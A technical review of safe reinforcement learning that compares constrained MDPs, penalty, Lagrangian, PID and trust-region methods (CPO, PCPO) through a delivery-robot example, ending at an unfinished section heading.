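# Safe reinforcement learning with known constraints: stronger guarantees and the need to specify constraints during training

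## What does it mean for a learning agent to satisfy a constraint?

Safe reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn by trial and error and must stay within safety limits while they do a task. Researchers apply it to robots, self-driving cars, drug dosing and power grids, where plain trial and error would include crashes, overdoses and blackouts. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) traces the discussion of risk to the 1990s. Eitan Altman's 1999 book on constrained Markov decision processes supplied the mathematical framework that most of the field still uses.

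The simplest way to steer an agent away from harm is to reduce its reward whenever harm occurs, but this gives little assurance that harm will be rare. Several families of methods offer stronger guarantees. All of them require someone to specify in advance what counts as unsafe, but "the agent satisfies the constraint" means quite different things across methods.

### Rewards, costs and limits

In reinforcement learning, an agent interacts with an environment step by step. At step $t$, the environment is in a state $s_t$ (for a robot, its position, speed and battery level). The agent picks an action $a_t$, receives a numerical reward $r_t$, and the environment moves to a new state. The agent's policy, $\pi$, is the rule it uses to pick actions, and it can be deterministic, with one fixed action per state, or randomised, with a probability for each action. An episode is one run from start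 to finish.

The agent aims for a high return, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Most formulations multiply a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, so that early rewards count for more. For example, at $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17 (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview*). The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from that state onward if it follows its policy.

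A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent usually doesn't know the transition probabilities and improves its policy by trying actions. This creates the safety problem, because an agent that learns only from consequences has to experience a bad one before it can learn to avoid it.

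A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a second signal. A cost function $c(s,a)$ assigns a number to each unsafe event, separately from the reward, and a cost limit $d$ caps the total:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d$$

*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) gives the general version of the problem, which can have several cost functions, each with its own limit. A policy that meets every limit is called feasible, and the agent looks for the feasible policy with the highest return.

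Discounting applies to harm as well as to reward, so at $\gamma = 0.99$ an accident at step 100 counts only 0.37 times as much as one at the start. The constraint applies to the average, written $\mathbb{E}$, over all the episodes that the policy might produce.

### A delivery robot

Suppose a delivery robot earns a reward of 10 on arrival and loses 1 for every step. The short route takes 4 steps and crosses a wet patch, where the robot slips with probability 0.2. The dry route takes 8 steps. A slip adds 1 to the cost function but doesn't change the reward, because the robot rights itself and still arrives on time. The cost limit is 0.1 per trip, and the trips are short enough that $\gamma$ can be 1.

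| Policy | Average return | Average cost | Average within the limit? | Can the robot slip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the short route | 6 | 0.2 | No | Yes |
| Always the dry route | 2 | 0 | Yes | No |
| Each route half the time | 4 | 0.1 | Yes, exactly | Yes |

If the robot takes the short route with probability $p$, its average return is $2 + 4p$ and its average cost is $0.2p$. The cost reaches the limit at $p = 0.5$, so the optimal solution to the CMDP is to choose the route by tossing a fair coin before each trip. Under this policy, the robot still slips on one trip in ten.

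The robot's coin toss reflects a general feature of CMDPs. Kushwaha and colleagues explain that when there are several constraints, an optimal policy may need to mix actions to land exactly on its limits. The robot needs such a mixture even with one constraint. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, regards this randomness as a defect and gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. Requiring a deterministic policy would leave the robot with only the dry route and halve its return. Computing the best deterministic policy is also NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case, though McMahan shows that an efficient algorithm can get close for many kinds of constraint.

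### Three strengths of guarantee

The CMDP constraint corresponds to an expected-cost guarantee, which limits the average cost over many episodes but allows single episodes to exceed the limit. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives the example of a policy that incurs no cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in each of the other 10. Its mean cost is 10, so it satisfies a limit of 25, even though one episode in ten has a cost of four times that limit.

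Real training runs produce the same pattern. Tetteh and Fleming tested standard algorithms on simulated navigation tasks with that cost limit of 25, running each finished policy for 100 episodes. On one task, the policies from Constrained Policy Optimization, a widely used algorithm, had a mean cost of 19, within the limit, but the worst tenth of their episodes averaged 139.

*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) includes a toy problem that makes it easy to calculate how much damage varies between episodes. Each time the agent goes left, it gets one unit of reward and one of damage. It can do this as often as it likes, and the episode ends when it goes right. If expected damage may be at most $c$, the best policy that goes left with the same probability each time uses probability $c/(1+c)$. For $c = 5$, this policy causes more than 5 units of damage in a third of episodes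 and more than 10 in about 13 percent. The best policy that must keep damage to 5 in every episode goes left exactly five times and then stops, which earns the same average reward. So a stricter constraint doesn't always reduce reward, though here the agent has to count how many times it has gone left.

The CMDP constraint averages costs over episodes and also sums them within each episode, so low costs at most steps can offset a high cost at a dangerous one. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) studies limits on the mean cost at each step, which rule out this offsetting between steps. These limits are tighter, but they still constrain only the average over episodes.

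A high-probability guarantee is a promise that violations occur with at most a stated probability. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the constraint for a whole episode, with a set of safe states $\mathcal{C}$ and a tolerance $\delta$:

$$\mathbb{P}\big(s_t \in \mathcal{C} \text{ for every } t\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

The robot slips at most once per trip, so its average number of slips and its probability of slipping are both 0.1. The two measures can differ when an episode can contain several unsafe events. Under a 10 percent limit on probability, one trip in ten could contain fifty slips, for an average of 5 slips per trip. A limit on the expected number of violations, however, also limits their probability. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) explains that the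 probability of at least one violation never exceeds the expected number of violations, so a limit of 0.1 on the expected number keeps the probability at or below 0.1.

Papers differ in what they mean by "with high probability". *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proves that, over the randomness of the learning process, there is a probability of at least $1-2\delta$ that every policy the agent tries keeps its *expected* cost within the limit. The paper notes that this does not bound the cost of any single trajectory. Applied to the robot with $2\delta = 0.05$, the theorem would give 95 percent confidence that the robot never adopts a policy that slips on more than a tenth of its trips. It would not imply that 95 percent of trips are free of slips.

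A hard guarantee means that the constraint holds at every step, provided the assumptions about the system are true. The robot's total cost on any trip is either 0 or 1, so keeping it below 0.1, or any other limit under 1, means never slipping. Only the dry route meets this constraint, and it earns the robot 2 per trip, compared with 4 for the coin toss. Wachi and colleagues note that stricter constraints usually lower the reward.

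*Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021), a survey written from the control-engineering side, defines three safety levels and puts limits on expected cost in the lowest one, "constraint satisfaction encouraged", alongside ordinary penalties. That ranking seems slightly harsh, since a true bound on average cost is valuable to someone who runs a thousand robots and pays for repairs, but it is fair from the viewpoint of a person standing next to one robot.

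### During training, after training, in deployment

Apart from its strength, a guarantee also has a period in which it holds. Suppose the robot starts with no information about the wet patch and takes the short route for its first hundred trips. It slips about twenty times before it settles on the coin toss. If the guarantee covers only the finished policy, none of those slips counts as a violation.

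Most methods for constraints on expected cost have a safety proof only for the policy after convergence, once learning has settled down, or no proof at all. Wachi and colleagues list 18 algorithms for expected total cost where the agent learns by acting in its environment. Twelve have no safety proof for either the training period or the policy after convergence, five have one only for after convergence, and one has both. By contrast, nine of the ten methods they list for constraints that must hold with certainty at every step have proofs for both periods. Researchers who work on such constraints tend to have physical machines in mind, and a machine can break early in training.

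Weak and strong guarantees can each hold during training or only afterward. Vignola and colleagues prove a comparatively weak property, bounded expected cost, for every training episode. Other researchers let an agent train without restriction and then formally verify the resulting policy, which can give a hard guarantee that begins only when training ends. Krasowski and colleagues exclude such work from their survey because they reserve "provably safe" for methods whose hard guarantees cover both training and operation. These methods typically rely on a safety filter, which checks each action before the agent carries it out.

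A guarantee also weakens as it covers more rounds of learning. In the analysis by Mestres and colleagues, the chance that the bound on the constraint fails grows in proportion to the number of policy updates. If that chance is one in a thousand per update, it can be as high as one in ten after a hundred updates, unless the agent collects more data at each update.

A guarantee carries over to deployment only if the world still behaves as it did when the agent learned, or as the designer's model describes it. If rain raises the robot's chance of slipping from 0.2 to 0.3, the same coin-toss policy has an average cost of 0.15 and is no longer feasible. The dry route keeps its hard guarantee as long as it stays dry. Brunke and colleagues point out more generally that a safety guarantee can rest entirely on what the designer assumed when setting up the problem.

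### What somebody has to know

Papers in this field often call a constraint "known" or "unknown" without saying which part of it they mean. A constraint has at least four parts, and a designer can know some of them without knowing the others.

The most basic choice is what counts as unsafe. For the robot, somebody decided that slips matter and wrote a cost function that registers them. Somebody also chose how much is allowed, which is 0.1 per trip. Wachi and colleagues call this combination a constraint tuple, which contains a cost function or a set of unsafe states, a threshold, and in some versions a discount factor. All seven formulations they review start from such a tuple, which an algorithm takes as input and cannot check for mistakes.

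A CMDP assumes that a cost signal arrives after each action, but a real robot has to detect its own slips, say with a wheel sensor. If the sensor misses half of them, the short route's measured average cost is 0.1. The robot will then take that route on every trip, appearing to stay within its limit while slipping twice as often as the designer meant to allow. The surveys mostly set this difficulty aside. Brunke and colleagues assume direct but possibly noisy measurements of the robot's state, and Krasowski and colleagues assume that the agent can observe the full state to within a bounded error.

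The remaining part is the dynamics, or how actions lead to danger. In the robot's case, the short route brings a slip with probability 0.2. Researchers usually mean uncertainty about the dynamics when they speak of safety under uncertainty. In the setting of Vignola and colleagues, the agent has the cost function and the limit from the start and must learn the dynamics. They point out that no policy can be certified as safe without some prior knowledge, so they assume a rough model with a known bound on its error, good enough to identify at least one safe policy before the first episode. For the robot, that could be a floor plan that marks the dry route. Methods with hard guarantees need more prior knowledge. Krasowski and colleagues require a model that covers everything the real system might do that affects safety, and they consider provably safe methods inapplicable where no such model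 exists.

An agent can make up for not knowing the dynamics by collecting data, since each trip helps it learn where it slips, but it can't learn from these trips about harms outside the cost function. A hazard is any state, action or event that causes harm, whether or not the constraints include it. Suppose the dry route runs past a nursery door, and the robot occasionally knocks over a child. The cost function counts only slips, so the recorded cost of the dry route is still 0, and a proof that the robot never exceeds its cost limit remains valid.

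## Why does a penalty in the reward give only a weak guarantee?

With a fixed penalty, the designer picks a weight $w$ before training, and the agent maximises its reward minus $w$ times the number of slips. This removes the constraint from the problem, so any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can train the agent. But the weight only sets the penalty for each slip, whereas the designer wanted to limit the number of slips. The agent will still slip whenever the extra reward exceeds the penalty.

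### A price on slipping

With this penalty, the delivery robot's short route is worth $6 - 0.2w$ on average, and its dry route is still worth 2. If the robot takes the short route with probability $p$, its average penalised return is

$$2 + p\,(4 - 0.2w)$$

This is a straight line in $p$, so the best policy lies at one end unless the line is flat. When $w$ is below 20, the robot always takes the short route and slips on a fifth of its trips, twice the limit. When $w$ is above 20, it always takes the dry route and gets only half the return possible within the limit. At exactly 20, every value of $p$ gives 2, so maximising the penalised reward doesn't single out the fair coin toss that solves the CMDP.

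The threshold of 20 comes from dividing the short route's advantage in return, 4, by its slip probability, 0.2. A designer who doesn't know the slip probability can't calculate the threshold. In the rain, when the slip probability is 0.3, the threshold falls to about 13.

### The case against fixed penalties

In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue against using fixed penalties in deep learning generally to enforce non-negotiable requirements, such as a safety level or a memory budget.

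A penalised problem can have a different solution from the constrained one, whatever the penalty's weight. For example, suppose the task is to minimise $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, subject to $\sin x \le \epsilon$. Cosine falls as $x$ grows, so the best allowed point is the largest $x$ that satisfies the constraint, $\arcsin \epsilon$. A penalty with a fixed weight $c$ changes the task to minimising $\cos x + c \sin x$. This curve bulges upward, so its lowest point is always at an end of the interval and never at $\arcsin \epsilon$. For $c$ below 1, the minimum is at $\pi/2$, which violates the constraint. For $c$ above 1, it is at 0, which satisfies the constraint but has the worst possible objective.

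Finding a workable penalty weight also takes repeated training. Ramirez and colleagues trained a small classifier of handwritten digits that had to keep at most half of its connections active. A weight of 0.001 left 84.5 percent active, and a weight of 1 left 25.3 percent. They then narrowed the range by bisection and reached 50.5 percent, within their tolerance of one percentage point, after five more runs, for a total of seven full training runs. The experiment doesn't show much harm from a bad weight, since training accuracy stayed above 99.9 percent throughout.

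The harm is clearer in Ramirez and colleagues' test on a simple classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70 percent. They tried the same 20 numbers, from 0 to 100, as penalty weights and as step sizes for a Lagrangian method, which adjusts the weight during training. None of the penalty weights gave 70 percent. The closest gave 75 percent, with an accuracy of 74 percent. The Lagrangian method gave 70 percent with 15 of the 20 step sizes, at an accuracy of 84 percent. Its weight settled at 1.83, between two neighbouring numbers on the list, and the researchers accept that a finer search might have found a fixed weight that works.

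They also object that penalties make a requirement easy to relax without anyone noticing. Anyone can check whether a cost limit is met, and raising the limit is a visible change. Lowering a penalty weight also relaxes the requirement, but it looks like routine tuning. For the robot, changing $w$ from 21 to 19 raises the slip rate from zero to one trip in five, but the change would appear in the training log only as a slightly different number.

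Ramirez and colleagues agree that a penalty better describes a soft preference with no meaningful threshold. They also grant that penalties are convenient and often give tolerable results, but a tolerable result can still fail to meet a requirement. Constrained training can oscillate or diverge, and a constraint that holds on the training data may fail on new data. They reply that a penalised version of the same problem is just as noisy and need not generalise any better. This seems right, but it doesn't show that a constrained method will meet its limit.

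### Penalties that recover the right answer

Some penalties have proven guarantees, and the most favourable case is a failure that must never happen. For systems without randomness in their dynamics, *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that any large enough finite penalty on failure makes the best policy both safe and optimal for the constrained task. "Safe" here means that the system avoids failure forever from every state where this is possible.

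The same result holds for the robot, even though its slips are random. If the limit is zero slips, any $w$ above 20 correctly leads to the dry route. The fixed penalty failed earlier only because the limit allowed some slips. Massiani and colleagues point out that designers often can't compute the smallest sufficient penalty, and that a very large one can cause poor exploration and numerical problems. Their theorem covers only the optimal policy, not the policies an agent tries while learning.

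A limit above zero calls for a different penalty, which applies only to the amount by which average cost exceeds the limit:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_R(\pi) - \kappa \max\{0,\; J_C(\pi) - d\}$$

Here $J_R$ is the average return, $J_C$ the average cost, $d$ the cost limit and $\kappa$ the weight. *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2022) uses this form, called an exact penalty because a finite $\kappa$ can give the same solution as the constrained problem. For that, $\kappa$ must be at least as large as the Lagrange multiplier, the rate at which the best return rises as the limit loosens. For the robot this rate is 20, since each extra 0.01 of permitted cost raises the best return by 0.2.

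With an exact penalty, the robot incurs no penalty until $p$ exceeds 0.5. Above 0.5, raising $p$ adds return at a rate of 4 and penalty at a rate of $0.2\kappa$, so any $\kappa$ above 20 makes the coin toss the single best policy. The designer can overestimate $\kappa$ without pushing the robot onto the dry route.

A penalty on the squared excess lacks this property. With a weight of 1,000 on the squared excess, the robot's average cost settles at 0.11, and no finite weight brings it down to 0.1. Squared penalties are smoother, though, and are still used. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) bases a learning method on a squared penalty but prefers the exact form when analysing non-smooth problems.

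An exact penalty differs from an ordinary penalty in the reward because whether a given slip is penalized depends on the robot's average over many trips, which the algorithm has to estimate. Zhang and colleagues show that the worst-case error of their approximation grows in proportion to the penalty weight $\kappa$, so $\kappa$ must be above an unknown threshold, but not too far above it. They either raise $\kappa$ gradually or rescale their estimates so that one value works across tasks. On one simulated task, their policies ended with an average cost of 0.51 against a limit of 0.5. They also trained an agent on a course with two kinds of obstacle, each with its own limit. When the penalty covered only one kind, the agent stayed within that limit but exceeded the other.

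A penalty can even limit the cost of each single episode if the agent tracks its costs. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) adds the cost so far to the state. It proves that an infinite penalty for exceeding the limit then gives the best policy among those that stay within the limit on every trajectory. In the robot example, only the dry route always stays within the limit.

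### Adjusting the weight during training

A Lagrangian method spares the designer the choice of weight by repeating three steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and measure its average cost $J_C$.
2. Update the weight: $\lambda_{k+1} = \max\{0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,(J_C - d)\}$, where $\eta$ is a step size.
3. Improve the policy on the reward minus $\lambda_{k+1}$ times the cost.

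The weight rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while it is under. Suppose the robot starts with a weight of 0.5, uses a step size of 10 and finds the best route for the current weight in every round. On the short route its average cost is 0.1 above the limit, so the weight rises by 1 per round. The robot spends 20 rounds on the short route, slipping twice as often as allowed, before the weight reaches 20.5. It then switches to the dry route, the weight drops to 19.5, and it switches back, alternating from then on. Over many rounds it slips on one trip in ten, which is exactly the limit, but it doesn't follow the coin-toss policy in any round.

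The weight $\lambda$ hovers around 20 because that value gives the lowest upper bound on the return of feasible policies. The bound comes from the Lagrangian, $J_R - \lambda(J_C - d)$, which for the robot equals $6 - 0.1\lambda$ on the short route and $2 + 0.1\lambda$ on the dry route. For any $\lambda$, no feasible policy can have a return above the larger of these two values. At $\lambda = 20$ both equal 4, so the lowest bound is 4, which is also the return of the coin toss. The difference between the lowest bound and the best feasible return is called the duality gap, and here it is zero. If the robot could use only deterministic policies, its best feasible return would be 2, and the gap would be 2.

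*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the gap is zero for CMDPs in general, provided that rewards and costs are bounded and some policy satisfies every constraint with some margin. For any two policies, there is a third whose visit frequency for each state and action is a weighted average of theirs, and its return and cost are the same weighted average. The curve of best achievable trade-offs therefore can't bend as it does in the cosine example, where every weight fails. *A Dual Perspective of Reinforcement Learning for Imposing Policy Constraints* (De Cooman and Suykens, 2024) explains the result through linear programming. Written in terms of visit frequencies, the problem has a linear objective and linear constraints, and such problems never have a gap.

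The theorem has limits in practice. When the policy is a neural network, Paternain and colleagues bound the gap by an amount proportional to the network's approximation error. They note that many networks output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions, which rules out some policies. Their convergence proof assumes that the learning algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy for every penalty weight used during training. The gap can also reappear if the constraint has to hold for a range of possible transition probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the gap vanishes when the range shrinks to a single value.

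### Oscillation and a fix from control engineering

Even if the right penalty weight exists, training may have trouble converging to it. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) observe that the standard weight update is what control engineers call integral control, because the weight is a running total of past violations. When the cost has been above the limit for a long time, the weight peaks just as the cost gets back down to the limit, so it keeps pushing the cost lower. The weight then shrinks until the cost rises above the limit again. They saw oscillation or slow-settling overshoot in most environments of Safety Gym, a collection of simulated robot navigation tasks.

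Their remedy is the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, a standard tool for regulating machines:

$$\lambda_k = \max\{0,\; K_P\,\Delta_k + K_I\,I_k + K_D\,\partial_k\}$$

$\Delta_k$ is the current excess of cost over the limit, $I_k$ is the running total of excesses, kept at or above zero, and $\partial_k$ is the rise in cost since the previous round, or zero if the cost fell. Each of the three constants $K$ sets the strength of one term. The proportional term reacts to a violation at once. The derivative term raises the weight while the cost is still climbing toward the limit. The integral term is still needed because without it the weight would drop to zero whenever the cost held steady at its limit.

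If the robot shifts $p$ in small steps instead of jumping between routes, the standard update makes $p$ and the weight circle around 0.5 and 20. Adding a proportional term damps this motion, so they spiral inward to those values, and the robot ends up choosing its route by coin toss.

Because the weight can now change quickly, Stooke and colleagues predict reward and cost separately, so that a new weight doesn't make old predictions useless. They predict cost with a cost critic, a learned function that estimates the future cost of an action under the current policy. In their experiments, a large $K_I$ alone removed the oscillations but lowered the returns, because the weight swung between extremes. Adding the proportional term damped most oscillations and kept returns high over a wide range of settings.

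The benefit of PID may depend on the task. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID and standard Lagrangian training on its tasks, even after considerable tuning. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) still lists late correction and long violations as weaknesses of Lagrangian methods. It adds a correction that acts only while the policy is over its limit and depends on how sharply the cost responds to changes in the policy.

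### A task that no weighting solves

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) uses a three-state example to show that the robot's trouble with weights also occurs in other problems. An agent moves between a base and two posts. From the base it must go to one of the posts, and from a post it can either stay or return to the base. It has to spend at least a third of its time at each post, and otherwise as much time as possible at the base. Choosing between its two options by a fair coin toss at every step solves the problem, because the agent then spends exactly a third of its time in each place.

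If we replace the two requirements with rewards, the agent earns 1 per step at the base, $\lambda_1$ per step at one post and $\lambda_2$ per step at the other.

- If both weights are below 1, the agent does best by returning to the base at every opportunity. It spends half its time there, so at least one post gets a quarter or less.
- If either weight is above 1, the agent does best by settling permanently at the better-paid post.
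- If both weights equal 1, every place pays the same. Every policy is optimal, including the right one and all the wrong ones.

The zero duality gap doesn't solve this problem, because it ensures only that the right weights give the correct best *value*, and the agent needs a policy. A single weighted reward always has an optimal deterministic policy, but a CMDP often has only randomised solutions. In those cases, several policies are tied for best under the right weights, so maximising the weighted reward doesn't determine which one to use.

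If the weights keep changing, each weight grows with the shortfall at its post, so the agent heads for whichever post it has neglected. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the agent then meets every requirement on average over the long run, with probability one. Its expected reward falls short of the optimum by at most an amount proportional to the step size. The proof assumes bounded rewards, unbiased estimates and the existence of a policy that satisfies every requirement by some margin.

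But the agent never settles on an optimal policy. In the simulation, its probability of staying at one post jumped between 0 and 1, and only the average over time was a third. An engineer therefore can't stop the updates at some round and deploy the latest policy. The alternating robot would then either slip on every fifth trip or always take the detour. Gradual policy updates also delayed the switching. In one run, the weight crossed its threshold at about round 382,000, but the policy switched only at about round 390,000 because the agent had to relearn the other behaviour. These results apply to the standard update. Damping can remove the switching in some problems, including the robot's.

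The solution is to train one policy that takes the weights as extra inputs, and to keep updating the weights in deployment. In a test with four regions that required 20, 15, 10 and 5 percent of the agent's time, all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements. The guarantee is unusual because it applies to each individual trajectory. However, it holds only in the long run, so a robot could miss a requirement one week and make up for it later.

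### During training and after it

Penalty and Lagrangian methods mostly offer "safe convergence" (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025, *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*), which requires only the final policy to satisfy the limits. Stooke and colleagues note that convergence proofs for Lagrangian methods rely on changing the penalty weight more slowly than the policy. This slow change can prolong violations during training, because the agent may go through many policies that break the limit before the penalty takes full effect.

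| Method | During training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | No limit on cost | No limit on cost in general; no failures if the constraint forbids them all, the penalty is large enough and the agent finds the optimal policy |
| Exact penalty | No limit on cost | Average cost within the limit, if the weight is large enough and the agent finds the optimal policy |
| Lagrangian | Violations likely while the weight adjusts | Average cost within the limit if the policy converges to a solution; otherwise a long-run average within the limit, if the updates continue |
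| PID Lagrangian | Fewer violations in some experiments, without a proof | Same as Lagrangian |

Limits on average cost still allow individual episodes with very high costs. In *Saute RL*, a simulated car trained with a PID Lagrangian method had an average cost of 13.7 per episode, but about one episode in a hundred had a cost of 83 or more.

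## What do methods that constrain each policy update guarantee?

A Lagrangian method raises its penalty only after the agent has exceeded the cost limit. Other methods try to prevent violations by estimating the cost of a new policy before the agent runs it. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best known of these, CPO, as the first general-purpose algorithm to offer a guarantee about every neural-network policy used during training. The guarantee allows the cost to exceed the limit by an amount that depends heavily on the discount factor.

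### Estimating cost from old data

CPO starts from the cost advantage $A_C^\pi(s,a)$, which is the extra future cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ compared with following the current policy $\pi$ there. For any new policy $\pi'$, the change in average cost is exactly

$$J_C(\pi') - J_C(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi'},\, a\sim\pi'}\big[A_C^{\pi}(s,a)\big]$$

where $d^{\pi'}$ describes how often the new policy visits each state, with later visits discounted. The agent can't sample from $d^{\pi'}$, because it hasn't run the new policy yet. CPO therefore uses the states that the old policy visited, $d^{\pi}$, and calls the resulting estimate a surrogate.

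The surrogate is inaccurate when a change in one action alters how often the agent faces a later choice. Suppose the delivery robot can cross the wet patch quickly or slowly, and slips with probability 0.2 only if it crosses quickly. It takes the short route on half its trips and crosses quickly on half of those, so its average cost is 0.05. An update then raises both probabilities to 0.75. The surrogate predicts a cost of 0.1, which is the limit, because it calculates the effect of faster crossing as if the robot still reached the patch on only half its trips. The true cost is $0.2 \times 0.75 \times 0.75 = 0.1125$.

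Achiam and colleagues prove that the error can't exceed

$$\frac{2\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}\; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi}}\big[D_{TV}(\pi'\|\pi)[s]\big], \qquad \epsilon_C = \max_s \big|\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi'}[A_C^\pi(s,a)]\big|$$

$D_{TV}$ is half the sum of the absolute changes in action probabilities at a state, and $\epsilon_C$ is the largest expected cost advantage of the new policy in any state. One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ is already in the exact formula, and the other appears because a changed action can alter every later state.

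An algorithm could add this worst-case error to the surrogate and keep the total below the limit. If its first policy were feasible, all its later ones would be too. But when $\gamma$ is close to 1 the error term is so large that the policy would hardly move. CPO drops the term and limits the size of each update instead:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi}\big[A^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi}\big[A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big] \le d, \quad \bar D_{KL}(\pi\|\pi_k) \le \delta$$

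The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $\bar D_{KL}$ is another measure of how much the action probabilities have changed, averaged over the states that the old policy visits. The policies within distance $\delta$ form the trust region. A standard inequality says that the average $D_{TV}$ is at most $\sqrt{\delta/2}$ inside this region, which gives CPO's guarantee:

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

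### How much excess the bound permits

With a step size $\delta$ of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.99, $\sqrt{0.02} \times 0.99 / 0.01^2$ is about 1,400, so the average cost may exceed its limit by up to 1,400 times $\epsilon_C$. If each unsafe step costs 1, the discounted total cannot exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 100. The bound therefore rules nothing out unless $\epsilon_C$ is below about 0.07.

| Discount factor | Permitted excess, as a multiple of $\epsilon_C$ | Largest possible total cost | $\epsilon_C$ at which the bound reaches that total, even with a limit of 0 |
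|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 13 | 10 | 0.79 |
| 0.99 | 1,400 | 100 | 0.07 |
| 0.995 | 5,600 | 200 | 0.04 |

Achiam and colleagues used the last of these discount factors in their experiments, with a step size of 0.01 and cost limits between 0.1 and 10. With these settings, the theorem doesn't establish that the cost is near the limit, although they describe the guarantee as "near-constraint satisfaction".

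Violations can be small even when the bound is loose. A step size of 0.01 would let the robot raise its two probabilities from 0.5 only to about 0.57 in one update, and the surrogate would be off by about 0.001. $\epsilon_C$ also tends to shrink with the update, and is zero if the policy doesn't change. But $\epsilon_C$ is a maximum over all states, while the trust region limits an average, so behaviour in a rarely visited state can change a lot within a small step. A designer can expect small violations from CPO in practice, but the theorem doesn't provide a usable limit on their size.

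*Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) derives a similar update for problems that constrain the long-run average cost per step, with its own worst-case bound on violations. Using average cost avoids the need to choose a discount factor, but the bound still does not guarantee zero violations.

### CPO on simulated robots

Neural networks have too many parameters for CPO to solve each update exactly, so it approximates reward and cost as linear in the parameters and the KL divergence as quadratic. The resulting problem is small and quick to solve. Its solution includes a penalty weight on the cost, which CPO recomputes at each update instead of carrying over from the last one. CPO then shortens the step until the sampled estimates satisfy the constraint. If no policy in the trust region appears to satisfy it, CPO takes a step chosen only to lower the cost.

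Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on a point mass, a four-legged "ant" and a simple humanoid. In one task, the robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay in a strip narrower than the circle. In the other, the point mass and the ant collected apples among bombs. CPO kept the average cost close to the limit in all five combinations of robot and task, and almost exactly at the limit with the point mass. A Lagrangian method with the same trust region usually ended within the limit but exceeded it during training. For example, the ant stayed roughly within its limit until it learned to run at about update 350, when its cost rose faster than the penalty weight could adjust.

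Fixed penalties did worse in the ant's circle task. With a penalty weight of 1, the ant incurred very large costs, and with a weight of 5, it never learned to earn any reward.

In four of the five combinations, the researchers added a safety margin to the constrained cost. The margin was a learned prediction of whether the robot would soon enter an unsafe state, and the learning curves include it. In a separate comparison of true costs, the margin almost fully made up for CPO's approximation errors, though CPO came close to the limit even without it.

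### Projecting back to the feasible set

CPO can take several updates to recover from a bad policy. If the robot takes the short route on 80 percent of its trips, it needs about five updates with a step size of 0.01 to get back to 50 percent, and it slips too often in the meantime.

*Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) splits each update into two steps. The agent first takes a trust-region step that improves the reward and ignores the cost. It then moves to the nearest policy that satisfies the linearised cost constraint, measuring distance either by KL divergence or between the network's parameters. Only the first step has to stay in the trust region, so the robot could go from 80 percent to 50 percent in a single update.

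A long jump puts more weight on the surrogate, and the theory reflects this. When the current policy is feasible, the worst-case excess is the same as CPO's. When it exceeds the limit by $b$, the bound becomes

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2(\delta + b^2\alpha)}\;\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\alpha$ is larger if the cost responds only weakly to changes in the policy. So the guarantee is weakest when the agent most needs to recover. Results were better than the bound suggests: over two robot tasks and two traffic-control tasks, Yang and colleagues report 3.5 times fewer violations than earlier methods and about 15 percent more reward.

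### A condition at every state

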